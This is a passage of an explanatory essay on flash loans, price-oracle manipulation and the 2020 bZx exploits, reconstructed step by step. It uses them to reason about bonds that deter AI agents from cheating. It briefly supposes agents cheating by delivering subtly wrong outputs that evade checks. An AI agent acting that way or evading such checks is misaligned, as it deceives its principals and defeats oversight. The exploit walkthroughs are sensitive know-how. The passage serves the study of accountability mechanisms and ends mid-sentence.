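# Flash loans and borrowed leverage in protocol attacks, and what they imply for bounding an AI agent's gains

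## Why a bond must exceed the gain from cheating, and how blockchain lending works

Decentralized finance (DeFi) provides financial services, mainly lending and trading, through programs on a blockchain instead of through banks or brokers. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. A set of programs that offers one such service is called a protocol. In April 2022, an attacker took tens of millions of dollars from Beanstalk, a protocol that issued a dollar-linked token. The attacker did not need a fortune, because they borrowed enough to win a vote over the protocol's funds and repaid the loan within the same transaction.

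Cases like these are relevant to recent proposals by several research groups to keep AI agents honest with deposits. An AI agent here is a program that makes payments, places orders or calls other software on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. The agent, or the company behind it, deposits a sum called a bond and forfeits it if someone shows that the agent broke its commitments. The right size for the bond depends on how much the agent could gain by cheating, and borrowing makes that gain hard to infer from what the agent owns.

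### The deterrence condition

The economics of the bond is older than blockchains. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, took the expected punishment to be, as a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size: a $1,000 fine with one chance in ten of conviction weighs on the offender like a certain loss of $100. For a bond of size B, a probability p that the cheat loses it, and a gain G from cheating, deterrence requires

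p × B > G.

If the agent can gain $100 and loses its bond half the time, the bond has to be more than $200.

Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derived the same rule for employees. In their model, a worker posts a bond and then either works or shirks, and shirking is worth one unit. A shirker is caught with probability p, and then loses the bond and the wage but finds another job at the going rate. If the firm pays no more than that rate, losing the job costs the worker nothing, so only the bond deters shirking, and it must be at least 1/p. A firm that could demand any bond would therefore spend nothing on monitoring and rely on catching a few shirkers by chance. Real firms spend heavily on monitoring, and the economists wanted to explain why. One possible reason was that workers "cannot post bonds with liquid assets that they do not have".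 They thought this didn't adequately explain employers' behavior, since most workers have some savings and firms do not ask even for those. But a lack of assets still limits the bond a worker can post, and it limits an AI agent with a small balance in the same way.

An AI agent's chance of losing its bond depends heavily on how it cheats. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, puts the chance of detection near 1 when an agent substitutes a different output for the one it owes. For an output in the correct format with a subtly wrong meaning, the chance is near 0 if the only check compares digital fingerprints, and 0.70 to 0.90 if a person reviews the work. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), a working system caught violations in 63.6% of the benchmark runs that contained any, and in 79.8% once the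 agents kept more structured records. At a detection rate of 63.6%, the bond would have to be more than one and a half times the gain. It could need to be larger still, because a deliberate cheat would look for violations that the checks miss.

Many blockchains rely on validators, participants who confirm transactions and deposit a stake that the system can confiscate, or "slash", if they provably cheat. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, call such a system safe if the cost of corruption exceeds the profit from corruption. They define the cost as the minimum any attacker must incur and the profit as the maximum any attacker could extract, including through side bets on derivatives.

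Using the maximum gain is right because a bond is a flat penalty. Stigler pointed out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. An agent that has decided to forfeit its bond has the same reason to take as much as it can. G in the inequality is therefore the largest gain available to the agent, even if its usual opportunities for cheating are small.

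### Why the agent's own wealth looks like a safe bound

Nobody can directly observe the largest possible gain from cheating, and overestimating it is expensive because money held in a bond cannot earn a return elsewhere. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, include this opportunity cost in their model of AI-agent markets and find that it makes honest work less attractive. Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, makes the broader criticism that the cost of securing blockchains has to grow in line with the value they protect. A designer therefore has good reason to look for an observable quantity that caps the gain.

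Proposals for AI agents use different quantities to limit or deter cheating. Gatta and colleagues assume that a cheating agent takes a fixed share, up to all, of the business customers currently entrust to it, and they set the deposit at a smaller share of that business. Lost reputation and the cost of starting again under a new name must provide the rest of the deterrent. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) limits agents with budget ceilings that rise with the tier an agent has qualified for, and leaves the detailed design of forfeitable bonds to future work. Hua and colleagues let the company that runs the agent choose the payout for a broken promise. Their example is 0.1 ether (ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) from a reserve of 1 ether. The initial reserve must cover at least one payout, but the scheme does not tie the payout to what an agent would gain by cheating.

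The agent's own capital, the money it puts in and could lose, is perhaps the most natural cap on its gain from cheating. On a public blockchain, anyone can look up the balance of a known account. An agent with $1,000 cannot buy a million dollars' worth of tokens, so it cannot move the price in a large market or outvote large holders. If its gain never exceeds a small multiple of its wealth, a bond on the scale of that wealth will deter it, and the agent can more or less afford the bond.

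Borrowing can undermine this requirement because it can raise the gain from cheating without making the agent better able to post a bond. The gain can grow toward the system's reachable value, which is the total an attacker could remove if capital were no constraint. Suppose an agent with $1,000 could borrow enough to gain $10 million. Even if cheating were certain to be detected, the agent would need a bond more than ten thousand times its wealth. Whether such loans exist, and on what terms, depends on how blockchain lending works.

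### Smart contracts and transactions that can be undone

A smart contract is a program stored at an address on a blockchain. It can hold tokens and pay them out according to its rules. It runs when a user or another contract calls it, so a single call from a user may trigger a loan in one protocol, a trade in another and a deposit in a third.

All of these steps can belong to one atomic transaction, in which either every operation takes effect or none does. According to *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025), the one exception is the user's processing fee, known as gas, which the network keeps even when the transaction fails. If the fourth of five steps fails, the first three have no effect and the user loses only the fee.

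The survey *SoK* (2021), whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge", uses atomicity to divide the security problems of DeFi. Some attacks happen almost instantly and can fail at practically no cost, while others take time and expose the attacker to loss if they go wrong. An attacker who can undo the whole attempt whenever it would lose money risks very little capital, however much money the attempt moves.

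Atomicity also makes flash loans possible, which are loans without collateral that a borrower takes out and repays within one atomic transaction. If the repayment fails, the loan never takes effect.

### How a purchase moves a price

Much of the trading in DeFi goes through automated market makers. An automated market maker (AMM) is a contract that trades two tokens from its own reserves at a price that follows from a formula. Users supply the reserves and earn fees in return. The simplest formula keeps the product of the two reserves constant:

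x × y = k.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, give a small example with illustrative prices. A pool holds 10 ETH and 10 WBTC, a token that stands for bitcoin, so the product of the two amounts is 100 and the opening price is 1 ETH per WBTC. A trader pays in 10 ETH, which brings the pool to 20 ETH. The pool must keep 5 WBTC for the product to stay at 100, so the trader receives the other 5. The trader has paid 2 ETH per WBTC, double the opening price.

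The next buyer faces an even worse price. The price of a very small trade is the ratio of the reserves, which is now 20 to 5, or 4 ETH per WBTC. In general, paying an amount Δ into a reserve of x multiplies the price by (1 + Δ/x)². The same 10 ETH paid into a pool with 1,000 of each token would raise the price by only about 2%. The larger pool has more market depth, meaning that someone must trade more to move its price by a given amount.

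Suppose the trader now sells the 5 WBTC straight back. The reserves return to 10 and 10, and the trader recovers the 10 ETH, less the pool's fees. The trader needed 10 ETH to move the price but spent only the fees. Ordinarily this would be dangerous, because arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between markets, would rush to sell WBTC into the pool at the inflated price and leave the trader with a loss. Inside one atomic transaction, nobody else can trade between the two steps. The trader therefore needs the ETH only for a moment and can return almost all of it, which makes it worth borrowing.

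A distorted price in one small pool can harm more than the pool's own customers, because other protocols rely on it too. A smart contract cannot look up the price of an asset in the outside world, so it reads one from a price oracle. Some oracles collect prices from outside data providers, which the protocol then has to trust. Qin and colleagues describe a common alternative, taking the price from an exchange on the blockchain itself, and warn that flash loans can be used to manipulate such prices. A protocol that read the example pool just after the purchase would value WBTC at 4 ETH while every other market still priced it at 1 ETH.

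### Lending to strangers

Most DeFi lenders read an oracle every time they decide how much to lend. Borrowers on a blockchain are anonymous, so a lender cannot check their creditworthiness (Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues, 2025, *Cryptocurrencies and decentralised finance*). The protocol instead requires collateral, assets that the borrower pledges and the lender may keep if the loan goes unpaid. The collateral must usually be worth more than the loan, and Qin and colleagues found requirements of 125% to 150% of the loan's value. The loan-to-value ratio, the largest loan allowed as a share of the collateral's stated value, was therefore between about 67% and 80%.

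Prices move after the loan begins, so the protocol also sets a threshold for liquidation. A borrower might pledge tokens worth $150 for a loan of $100. If the tokens' value falls toward $100 and crosses the threshold, outsiders called liquidators may repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount, which rewards them for acting quickly.

These are in effect non-recourse loans, because the lender can take only the pledged collateral. A borrower whose debt exceeds the collateral's true value does best not to repay. The lender's protection therefore depends on the accuracy of the oracle's price. If that price is inflated, a lender that requires collateral worth 150% of the loan may hold collateral worth much less than it lent.

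Aave, the biggest lending protocol, reported $55 billion in deposits at the end of 2025 and 61.5% of the sector's active loans.

### Votes that anyone can buy

Many protocols let users change the rules by vote. They issue governance tokens, and holders with more tokens normally get more votes. According to *SoK*, proposals are written as executable code. A person needs a minimum number of tokens to submit a proposal, and the proposal needs a minimum number of votes, called the quorum, to take effect.

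Shareholders also vote in proportion to their holdings, but managers, courts and some delay usually stand between a shareholders' resolution and the company's bank account. In a protocol, the code that wins the vote may run as written. If that code can move the treasury's funds, a majority of the votes is worth whatever the treasury contains. Governance tokens can be bought, and sometimes borrowed, like any other token.

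### Two meanings of leverage

People use the word "leverage" for two things that affect a bond differently.

A borrower can use a loan to change the price in a pool or the result of a vote, then profit from a protocol that acts on the new price or rules. The loan must be large enough, and last long enough, to make that change. If a vote requires a two-thirds majority, an attacker with 60% of the votes gains nothing, but one with 67% may gain everything. The borrower may need no capital of their own except to pay fees.

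**Leverage as exposure** means borrowing to multiply the payoff from a price change, whoever or whatever causes it. In margin trading, a platform lends a trader money to hold a larger position than the trader could otherwise afford. A trader with $100 and fivefold leverage holds a $500 position, so a 10% rise earns $50 instead of $10, and a 20% fall loses the full $100. Users can get the same effect from over-collateralized lending by repeatedly pledging tokens, borrowing against them, and buying more tokens to pledge. At a loan-to-value ratio of two-thirds, this can turn $100 into a position of almost $300. *DeFi Lending* (2026), a Bank of Canada study of Aave, found many users doing this.

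Leveraged exposure is easier for a designer to handle than a borrowed input. For own capital W, a leverage multiple m and a price change r, the gain is m × W × r. If the platform caps m and the trader cannot control r, the gain stays proportional to wealth, so a bond proportional to wealth still works, with a larger multiplier. The gain from a borrowed input is not proportional to wealth, because its limit depends on how much lenders have available and how much the attacked protocol can pay out. A trader who borrows to push a price while holding a leveraged position on that same price also controls r, so capping m no longer keeps the gain in line with wealth.

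## Flash loans as a form of credit

A flash loan needs no collateral but must be repaid, usually with a fee, within the atomic transaction that issues it. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-3156* sets a standard that lets borrowers deal with different lenders in the same way.

Nobody can intervene by hand while a transaction runs, so the borrower has to write the whole plan into a contract beforehand. Qin and colleagues traced an example from July 31, 2020, when two exchange pools were trading USDC and DAI, both tokens linked to the dollar, at slightly different prices. The transaction went as follows:

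1. The borrower's contract requested 2.048 million USDC from a flash lender.
2. The lender's contract sent the tokens and let the borrower's contract run.
3. The borrower's contract exchanged the USDC for DAI in one pool.
4. It exchanged the DAI for a larger amount of USDC in the other pool.
5. It repaid the loan, and the borrower kept 16,182 USDC.

The profit was about 0.8% of the loan. A trader with $1,000 and no loan would have earned around $8 at that rate.

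### Where the money comes from

Mandin distinguishes three designs: basic flash loans, flash swaps and flash mints.

A basic flash loan comes from a lending pool such as Aave's, where depositors leave tokens to earn interest. The borrower can take as much of a token as the pool holds and must return the same token. Aave charged a fee of 0.09% in 2020, and its current documentation gives a starting rate of 0.05%, which governance votes can change. At 0.05%, a $100 million loan costs $50,000, which the borrower can pay out of the proceeds.

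A flash swap lends tokens from an exchange pool's reserves. Uniswap, a large exchange built from AMM pools, sends a buyer's tokens before it checks for payment, so the buyer can use them before paying. According to Uniswap's *Flash Swaps*, the borrower may pay with the pool's other token, as in any trade, for a fee of about 0.30%. A borrower who returns the same token pays slightly more. Only 99.7% of the returned tokens count toward repayment, so someone who borrowed 1,000 tokens must return 1,000 / 0.997, or about 1,003.01.

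A flash swap can borrow no more than one pool's reserves, but newer designs have loosened that limit. Uniswap v4 keeps all its pools in a single contract, so a borrower can take the exchange's whole balance of a token at once. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2024) noted in an audit that v4 also makes flash loans free.

In a flash mint, the issuer of a token creates new units for the borrower and destroys them on repayment, so the loan needs no existing stock of money. The best-known issuer offering this is MakerDAO, now called Sky, which issues DAI. The software could create up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1 tokens, but holders of the governance token set a lower cap. MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* proposed a maximum of 500 million DAI and a fee of 0.05%. Spark's glossary of DeFi terms lists the same maximum but a fee of zero.

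### History and volume

The start-up Marble proposed "flash lending" in July 2018, and crypto.news' *Introducing Marble* reported at the time that a public test version was available on Ethereum. But Mandin does not count Marble as the first to implement the idea successfully. According to *Flashot* (2021), some protocols may have allowed such loans implicitly from 2019, before Aave offered them openly. Aave published its contract on January 8, 2020, and on January 17 made its first flash loan of $33.10 in DAI, apparently for arbitrage. Less than a month later, attackers used flash loans against bZx, a margin-trading protocol.

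Flash loan use grew quickly. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave by September 20, 2020. A later update of *Towards A First Step to Understand Flash Loan and Its Applications* (2020) found 76,303 flash loan transactions across three lenders by the end of January 2021. Mandin counted nearly 24 million loans worth over $3 trillion across 11 blockchains by January 2025, including 10 million loans worth more than $2 trillion in 2024.

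These totals measure turnover. A pool gets its money back within the same transaction and can lend it again immediately, so $2 trillion of lending requires only a small fraction of that in deposits. More recent figures cover only Aave. Cryptonews, citing a social media post, reported that Aave made over $7.5 billion of flash loans in 2025, up to early July. If total lending in 2025 was close to the 2024 level, other lenders supplied almost all of it. EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026) gives Aave's size on November 10, 2026, as a measure of the money available to borrow. That sum is spread over several blockchains, so no single transaction could borrow all of it.

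Mandin classed over 75% of the loans as arbitrage, which brings prices in different pools back into line. Liquidators also use flash loans to pay off failing debts and repay the loans by selling the collateral they receive. This helps lending protocols stay solvent even when no liquidator has spare cash.

A third legitimate use is to rearrange existing debts. Suppose someone has pledged ETH for a loan they have already spent, and now wants to pledge a different token. They can repay the old loan with a flash loan, exchange the released ETH for the other token, pledge that for a new loan, and use the new loan to repay the flash loan. Without the flash loan, they would have to find the money to repay the old loan first.

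Two other uses, attacks and wash trading, are harmful. Wash trading means trading with no real change in position to make a market look busy. The typical arbitrage or wash-trading loan was for around $100 or less, while loans for attacks averaged millions of dollars. The 75% share for arbitrage is therefore a share of the number of loans, and indicates little about where the largest sums went. Mandin could not classify some of the loans (more than 13%), and suspects that many of these were unreported attacks, because their average size was close to that of known attacks.

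### Why the lender needs neither trust nor collateral

A flash lender does not face an ordinary lender's risk that the borrower will keep the money, because a loan that is not repaid never takes effect. OpenZeppelin (2020) compared a flash loan to a "Schrödinger loan". The lender does not need to know who the borrower is, what they own or what they plan to do, and can offer its entire pool to an anonymous account.

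This protection depends on the lender's contract checking repayment correctly, so Qin and colleagues make an exception for software flaws. Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* (2025) describes Sui, a blockchain that builds the protection into its programming language.

Flash lending also costs a pool almost nothing once the software exists, because the borrower pays for the processing and the pool ends the transaction with at least as much as it started with. Mandin argues that competition should therefore push fees toward zero, and the data fit this. Of 93 lenders, 18 never charged a fee, and the average fee across all loans was about 0.003%. Lenders earned just over $90 million in total, about a third of it from loans that funded known attacks.

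### What a failed attempt costs

If the plan would lose money, the borrower's contract cannot repay the loan, and the transaction fails. The borrower then owes the lender nothing, not even the loan fee. They still pay gas, as *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) points out.

Mandin found a median gas cost of three cents for a flash loan transaction across the 11 blockchains. The cost is higher on Ethereum. In *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, a Bank of England staff blog post, Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei found that transactions with Aave flash loans cost roughly 15 times as much as a standard one because they involve many more steps. Gas cost depends on the amount of computation, not the amount borrowed. At three cents per attempt, a plan that works once in 10,000 tries costs about $300 in gas.

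Some traders already operate this way. *To Wait or To Probe* (2026) studied arbitrage bots on Base, a low-fee blockchain. Some bots look for a price difference only once their transaction is running, even though many attempts find nothing. These bots accounted for 50–60% of weekly arbitrage volume until Base introduced Flashblocks, a faster way of publishing transactions, and for about 30% afterward.

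An attacker still needs skill to find a flaw and write the contract that exploits it. A failed transaction stays on the public record, where defenders can study it. Anyone who sees a profitable transaction before the network processes it may copy it and take the profit.

### How flash loans differ from other credit

An over-collateralized loan can last for months, but the pledged assets limit its size. Margin credit can exceed the trader's deposit, but the platform keeps control of the assets and can sell them if the position loses too much. A flash lender restricts only the duration of the loan. It asks for no deposit and does not control what the borrower does.

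That restriction rules out many uses. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) gives the example of sandwiching, in which a trader buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it. The other person's purchase is a separate transaction, so a flash loan cannot last through it.

Flash loans also cannot fund a trade between two blockchains. *Cross-Chain Arbitrage* (2025) describes a trader who bought 2.629 WBTC on Ethereum for 50 ETH and sent it to Arbitrum, another blockchain, where the price was higher. Rather than wait for the transfer, the trader took an ordinary loan of 2.629 WBTC from Aave on Arbitrum, sold it at once for a profit of 0.5 ETH, and repaid the loan when the original WBTC arrived about seven minutes later. While the loan was open, the trader owed interest and bore the risk that prices would move.

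A flash loan can help a user set up a longer-lasting leveraged position, but it does not remove the need for collateral. In an example from Uniswap, a user has 3 ETH when one ETH is worth 200 DAI. The user borrows another 3 ETH in a flash swap and pledges all 6, worth 1,200 DAI, to Maker. At a collateral requirement of 150%, the user can borrow up to 800 DAI and needs about 605 DAI to pay for the flash swap. The user ends up with twice the original exposure to the price of ETH and a debt of about 605 DAI. The user could have reached the same position in more steps by borrowing repeatedly, and the user's own 3 ETH still limits its size.

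### When a trader should borrow

Mandin models a trader who waits for a profitable opportunity and can fund it with idle capital, a flash loan or both. The trader maximizes

ρ × [π(A) − F × (R_f + θ_f)] − K × R, subject to F + K ≥ A.

Here A is the amount of money used, K is the trader's own capital, and F is the flash loan. The probability of finding an opportunity is ρ, and π(A) is the payoff from using A. For each dollar borrowed, R_f is the lender's fee and θ_f is the extra gas. R is the interest a dollar of idle capital could have earned elsewhere. The constraint requires the trader's capital and the loan together to cover the amount used.

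The cost of the flash loan is inside the brackets because the trader pays it only if an opportunity appears. The trader pays for idle capital either way. A borrowed dollar therefore has an expected cost of ρ × (R_f + θ_f), compared with R for an idle one, so the trader should use flash loans when

ρ < R / (R_f + θ_f).

Suppose idle money could earn 0.01% a day and a flash loan costs 0.05%. The threshold is then 0.2, so a trader should borrow if opportunities appear on fewer than one day in five and hold cash if they appear more often. If the lender charges no fee and gas is negligible, borrowing is better however often opportunities appear. The model predicts more flash loans when fees and gas are low, interest rates are high and opportunities are rare. Flaws in protocols are very rare opportunities, so an attacker would have little reason to keep millions of dollars idle waiting for one.

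In the model, a trader who uses flash loans maximizes profit by borrowing until the last dollar adds as much to the payoff as it costs: π′(F) = R_f + θ_f. This condition does not depend on the trader's wealth, so someone with $1,000 and someone with $1 billion would take the same loan and make the same profit.

Gas in the model is a cost per dollar borrowed, but the actual gas cost of a given plan is nearly fixed, which favors large loans even more. Traders in the model can also hold as much capital as they like. A real trader who lacks the money may need to borrow even when holding cash would be cheaper, and Mandin lists such capital constraints as a separate reason to use flash loans.

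### Do flash loans cause attacks?

After the bZx attacks, Haseeb Qureshi argued in *Flash Loans* that such attacks would become normal, and stressed that the attackers had started with "basically nothing". Saggers and colleagues worried that nearly unlimited borrowing without collateral gives criminals many low-risk ways to attack, which makes protocols more expensive to protect. They found that four of the five largest flash loans from Aave funded attacks.

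Others blame the protocols that lost the money. After an attacker took $197 million from the lending protocol Euler in 2023, Blockworks' *Flash Loans Expose Growing Gap in DeFi Insurance* blamed vulnerable code. An opinion piece in CoinDesk blamed price oracles that rely on a single exchange, because anyone with enough money could manipulate them. OpenZeppelin welcomed flash loans in 2020 because with them "anybody can be a whale" (a very large holder). On this view, flash loans only give everyone an ability that rich traders already had.

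The flaws that attackers exploit are in the protocols' code, and flash loans do not create them. Saggers and colleagues found that only 45 of roughly 150 recorded attacks used flash loans. A failed attack costs only the gas because all its steps run in one atomic transaction, and this is equally true for a rich trader who uses their own money instead of a flash loan.

But the number of people who can exploit a flaw matters too. If an attack requires $500 million for a few seconds, few people could fund it themselves. With a flash loan, anyone who finds the flaw and can pay for gas may be able to carry it out. *CeFi vs. DeFi* takes the middle position that flash loans give attackers instant access to billions of dollars but are not the underlying weakness. "Amplifier" is therefore the more accurate word, although some attacks would probably never have happened without the loan. The distinction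 hardly matters for sizing a bond, because either way the attacker may own far less than they can take.

Some of the remedies that Saggers and colleagues discuss, such as code audits and oracles that combine many sources, would repair the flaws. Time-locks, which delay certain actions, target the loan itself, because a flash loan must be repaid within the transaction that issues it.

Supporters also argue that flash loans make DeFi safer in the long run. Sky's *Dai Flash Mint* lists earlier discovery of capital-intensive exploits as a benefit. Mandin's data offer some support for this argument. A new design typically suffers one or more attacks, at the expense of its depositors, and users then move their money to more secure contracts.

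## Moving a price with borrowed money: the bZx attacks

In February 2020, lenders on bZx lost part of their deposits in two flash loan attacks three days apart. The protocol's developers had learned of a closely related weakness months earlier and had tried several times to fix it.

### The warning

*Taking undercollateralized loans for fun and for profit*, by the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun, described how anyone could borrow more than their collateral was worth from bZx and from DDEX, another platform for leveraged trading. Both platforms read prices from exchanges on the blockchain. In a single transaction, an attacker could make trades that moved such a price, borrow while the price was wrong, and then reverse the trades. Kohli's *Announcing DeFi Audits & The Holistic bZx Post-Mortem* dates samczsun's post to September 30, 2019.

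According to samczsun, the platforms confused two kinds of accuracy. An exchange's price is accurate if someone can trade at it, but a lender needs a price close to what the collateral would fetch in the wider market. A large enough purchase on an exchange can push its price far from the wider market's.

samczsun tested the idea in simulations. On DDEX, a simulated attacker raised the apparent price of DAI from $1 to $16, and could then borrow all of the platform's available ETH, about 122 ETH, against 2,435 DAI. The gain was 72 ETH. DDEX responded by refusing to value DAI below $0.95 or above $1.05.

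bZx took longer to fix. It read prices from Kyber, a service that sends each trade to whichever of several reserves offers the best rate, and it trusted only reserves that Kyber's team had approved. samczsun found an approved reserve for an obscure token, WAX, whose price anyone could set by placing an order, and simulated a gain of 1,171 ETH. bZx then restricted which tokens it would accept as collateral. samczsun found the same problem with DAI, which was on the new list, and after bZx had fixed that, with a third token, REP.

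The simulated attackers used a starting balance rather than a flash loan. They gained 2,446 ETH starting with 250 ETH in the DAI simulation, and 2,426 ETH starting with 5,000 ETH in the REP simulation. The gains were almost the same despite the 20-fold difference in starting balance because both attacks emptied bZx's pool of ETH, so the size of the pool determined the gain.

bZx's last repair was a spread check, which rejected a loan if the gap between the buying and selling prices was too wide. samczsun thought this would work as long as each token had at least one reserve on Kyber that an attacker could not manipulate. Kohli later criticized it as a patch that left the real problem, easily moved prices, in place.

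### February 15: making bZx overpay

The first attack used a different flaw. Uniswap's pool for trading ETH against WBTC held about 2,818 ETH and 77 WBTC, so the opening price was 36.55 ETH per WBTC. Qin and colleagues reconstructed what happened in the main transaction:

1. The attacker borrowed 10,000 ETH from dYdX, a trading platform whose flash loans were almost free.
2. They pledged 5,500 ETH to Compound, a lending protocol, and borrowed 112 WBTC.
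3. They deposited 1,300 ETH with bZx and opened a position with fivefold leverage that would gain if WBTC rose against ETH. bZx added 4,337.62 ETH of its lenders' money and spent the total, 5,637.62 ETH, on 51.35 WBTC from Uniswap.
4. The attacker sold the 112 WBTC from Compound to the same Uniswap pool for 6,871.41 ETH.
5. They repaid dYdX and had 71.41 ETH left.

In step 3, bZx paid 109.79 ETH per WBTC, three times the opening price. Its trade added twice as much ETH as the pool already held, which under the constant-product formula raised the price of the next small trade about ninefold. The attacker could therefore sell 112 WBTC at an average of 61.35 ETH each, far above the price elsewhere.

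The 71 ETH was only a small part of the gain. The attacker still had 5,500 ETH at Compound, pledged against a debt of 112 WBTC. Over the next two days they bought 112 WBTC in small amounts for 4,377.72 ETH, repaid Compound and recovered the pledged ETH. The total gain was

5,500 − 4,377.72 + 71.41 = 1,193.69 ETH.

Qin and colleagues value this at $350,000, but at the ETH price they give for that day, it is worth about $316,000. The main transaction and the 74 that followed cost $132.36 in fees.

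This attack combined the two kinds of leverage. The attacker opened a leveraged position to push more than 4,300 ETH of other people's money into a small pool, where they planned to sell. They did not care whether the position itself made money, and abandoned it along with the 1,300 ETH deposit.

### The missing check and the two-day wait

bZx read the correct price throughout. Korantin Auguste's analysis, reposted as *bZx First Hack*, found that bZx queried Kyber for the price in both directions and received normal market rates. The loss came from the purchase itself. Leveraged positions at bZx had a safety margin of at least 20%, enough to absorb an ordinary price impact. For larger impacts, the code was supposed to check after the purchase that the position was still solvent and cancel the transaction if it was not, but a logic error skipped that check. Quantstamp's *Market Dynamics of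 the 1st bZx Hack* stresses that the attacker needed both the error and a thin market. In a deep pool, bZx would have paid close to the market price, and the missing check would not have mattered.

The attack also carried some risk. The flash loan transaction would have failed harmlessly if the attacker could not repay dYdX, but most of the gain remained at Compound for up to two days, exposed to price changes. The attacker had borrowed almost as much WBTC as Compound allowed, so by Qin and colleagues' figures, a rise of about 1% in WBTC against ETH would have exposed the position to liquidation. If WBTC had risen above 49.10 ETH, the debt would have exceeded the value of the collateral, and the attacker would have done best to abandon the position.

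Even then, the attacker would have kept the 71 ETH. They risked losing most of the gain, but almost none of their own capital.

The finance professor Varma argues in *bZx attack translated into mainstream finance* that speed and anonymity cannot fully explain why bZx failed to recover its money, because the attacker's gain sat in a known Compound account throughout the two-day wait. bZx's margin loan was non-recourse, so bZx could take the 51 WBTC in the abandoned position but had no claim on the Compound account. In ordinary finance, a court could decide that both positions belonged to the same person and use the gain on one to cover the loss on the other, but no court could do this inside DeFi.

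### February 18: inflating the collateral

The second attack was much closer to samczsun's warning. It used sUSD, a dollar-linked token issued by the protocol Synthetix. One ETH normally bought about 268 sUSD. bZx judged the price from two sources, a Uniswap pool and a Kyber reserve, and both were small. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself.
2. They spent 540 ETH on sUSD at Uniswap and 360 ETH at Kyber. This drove the price at both to between 106 and 109 sUSD per ETH, so that sUSD appeared to be worth about two and a half times as much as before.
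3. They spent another 3,517.86 ETH on sUSD at Synthetix, which still sold it at the normal price.
4. They pledged all of the sUSD, about 1.1 million tokens, to bZx and borrowed 6,799.27 ETH.
5. They repaid the flash loan.

The attacker had 3,082.14 ETH of the flash loan unspent, so after repayment they kept

3,082.14 + 6,799.27 − 7,500 = 2,381.41 ETH,

or about $634,900. The fee was $118.79.

The attacker used only a fifth of the money spent on sUSD to move its price, and the rest to buy collateral cheaply. *bZx Hacked Again! Hacker made more than 2378 ETH* (Mudit, 2020) noted that Synthetix sold sUSD for about a dollar per token because it was meant to be worth a dollar. At that price, bZx's 150% collateral requirement would have limited the loan to about 2,730 ETH. The inflated price allowed a loan about two and a half times that size.

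The spread check did not stop the attack. OpenZeppelin explained that the attacker moved two price sources at the same time, and that bZx did not treat one of them as the kind of source the check covered. sUSD did not meet samczsun's condition that at least one reserve be hard to manipulate.

*A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) proves in general that an attacker with enough tokens to move the price can take out an undercollateralized loan, leaving the pool to bear the part of the debt that the collateral does not cover. In that model, the attacker then reverses the first trade to restore the price. The bZx attacker did not need to do this, because they had pledged everything they bought and did not intend to reclaim it. The attack was therefore complete in one transaction, with no open position to manage and no exposure to later price changes.

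### Who lost the money

In both attacks, the people who had deposited ETH with bZx for others to borrow lost more than the attackers gained.

After the first attack, bZx's lenders were owed 4,337.62 ETH and held 51.35 WBTC, worth about 2,007 ETH. They had lost 2,331 ETH, almost twice what the attacker gained. Much of the difference went to arbitrageurs. The attacker had sold so much WBTC to Uniswap that its price there fell to 11.50 ETH, less than a third of its starting level. Qin and colleagues estimate that the arbitrage was worth 26.89 WBTC, or about 1,050 ETH. Auguste found one trader who made 315 ETH from it in a single transaction.

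The second attacker kept a larger share of the lenders' loss. The lenders had exchanged 6,799 ETH for sUSD worth 4,099 ETH, a loss of 2,700 ETH. The attacker kept all of this except the 319 ETH they overpaid for sUSD while driving up its price.

CoinGeek's *DeFi platform bZx to compensate users after successive hacks* reported that bZx's founder, Kyle Kistner, had promised that users would not bear the losses. According to Synthetix's *bZx sUSD update*, the Synthetix Foundation agreed to take back the abandoned sUSD and return about 3,500 ETH. The exchange gave bZx the currency its lenders were owed but did not cover the shortfall.

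After the first attack, Nexus Mutual, a member-owned insurer, had to decide whether to pay claims. It covered users against failures in a protocol's code but not against bad trades. *Clockwork Finance* (2021) observes that the attack fits both descriptions, since the attacker sold into a mispriced market and bZx's code had created the mispricing. The members decided to pay because bZx's developers had clearly intended the check that the attacker got around. Nexus Mutual's *bZx hack* puts the total payment at $33,720.10, a small part of the loss.

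bZx also changed where it got its prices. The Block's *bZx outlines changes in development framework after DeFi lending protocol exploits* (2020) reported that it would rely at first on Chainlink, a network that supplies prices from outside data providers.

### What better choices would have earned

Qin and colleagues then asked how much each attacker could have made from the same sequence of steps with better-chosen amounts. They wrote each step as a function that takes the current balances and prices and returns the new ones. Chaining the functions gives the final gain as a function of the amounts the attacker chooses, and standard optimization software can search for the maximum.

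For the first attack there are two choices: how much ETH to pledge to Compound, which determines the amount of WBTC borrowed (W), and how much ETH to deposit with bZx (d). If selling the WBTC to Uniswap brings in E, the gain is

E − d − 39.08 × W.

The attacker loses the deposit and must later buy back the WBTC at the market price of 39.08 ETH each. The pledged ETH does not appear because the attacker recovers all of it. The software must also stay within what each protocol can supply: 10,000 ETH from the flash lender, 155.70 WBTC from Compound and 4,858.74 ETH from bZx's lenders.

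The best answer, found in about six milliseconds, was to pledge 2,470 ETH and deposit 1,456 ETH, for a gain of 2,779 ETH. The difference from the real attack comes from two mistakes.

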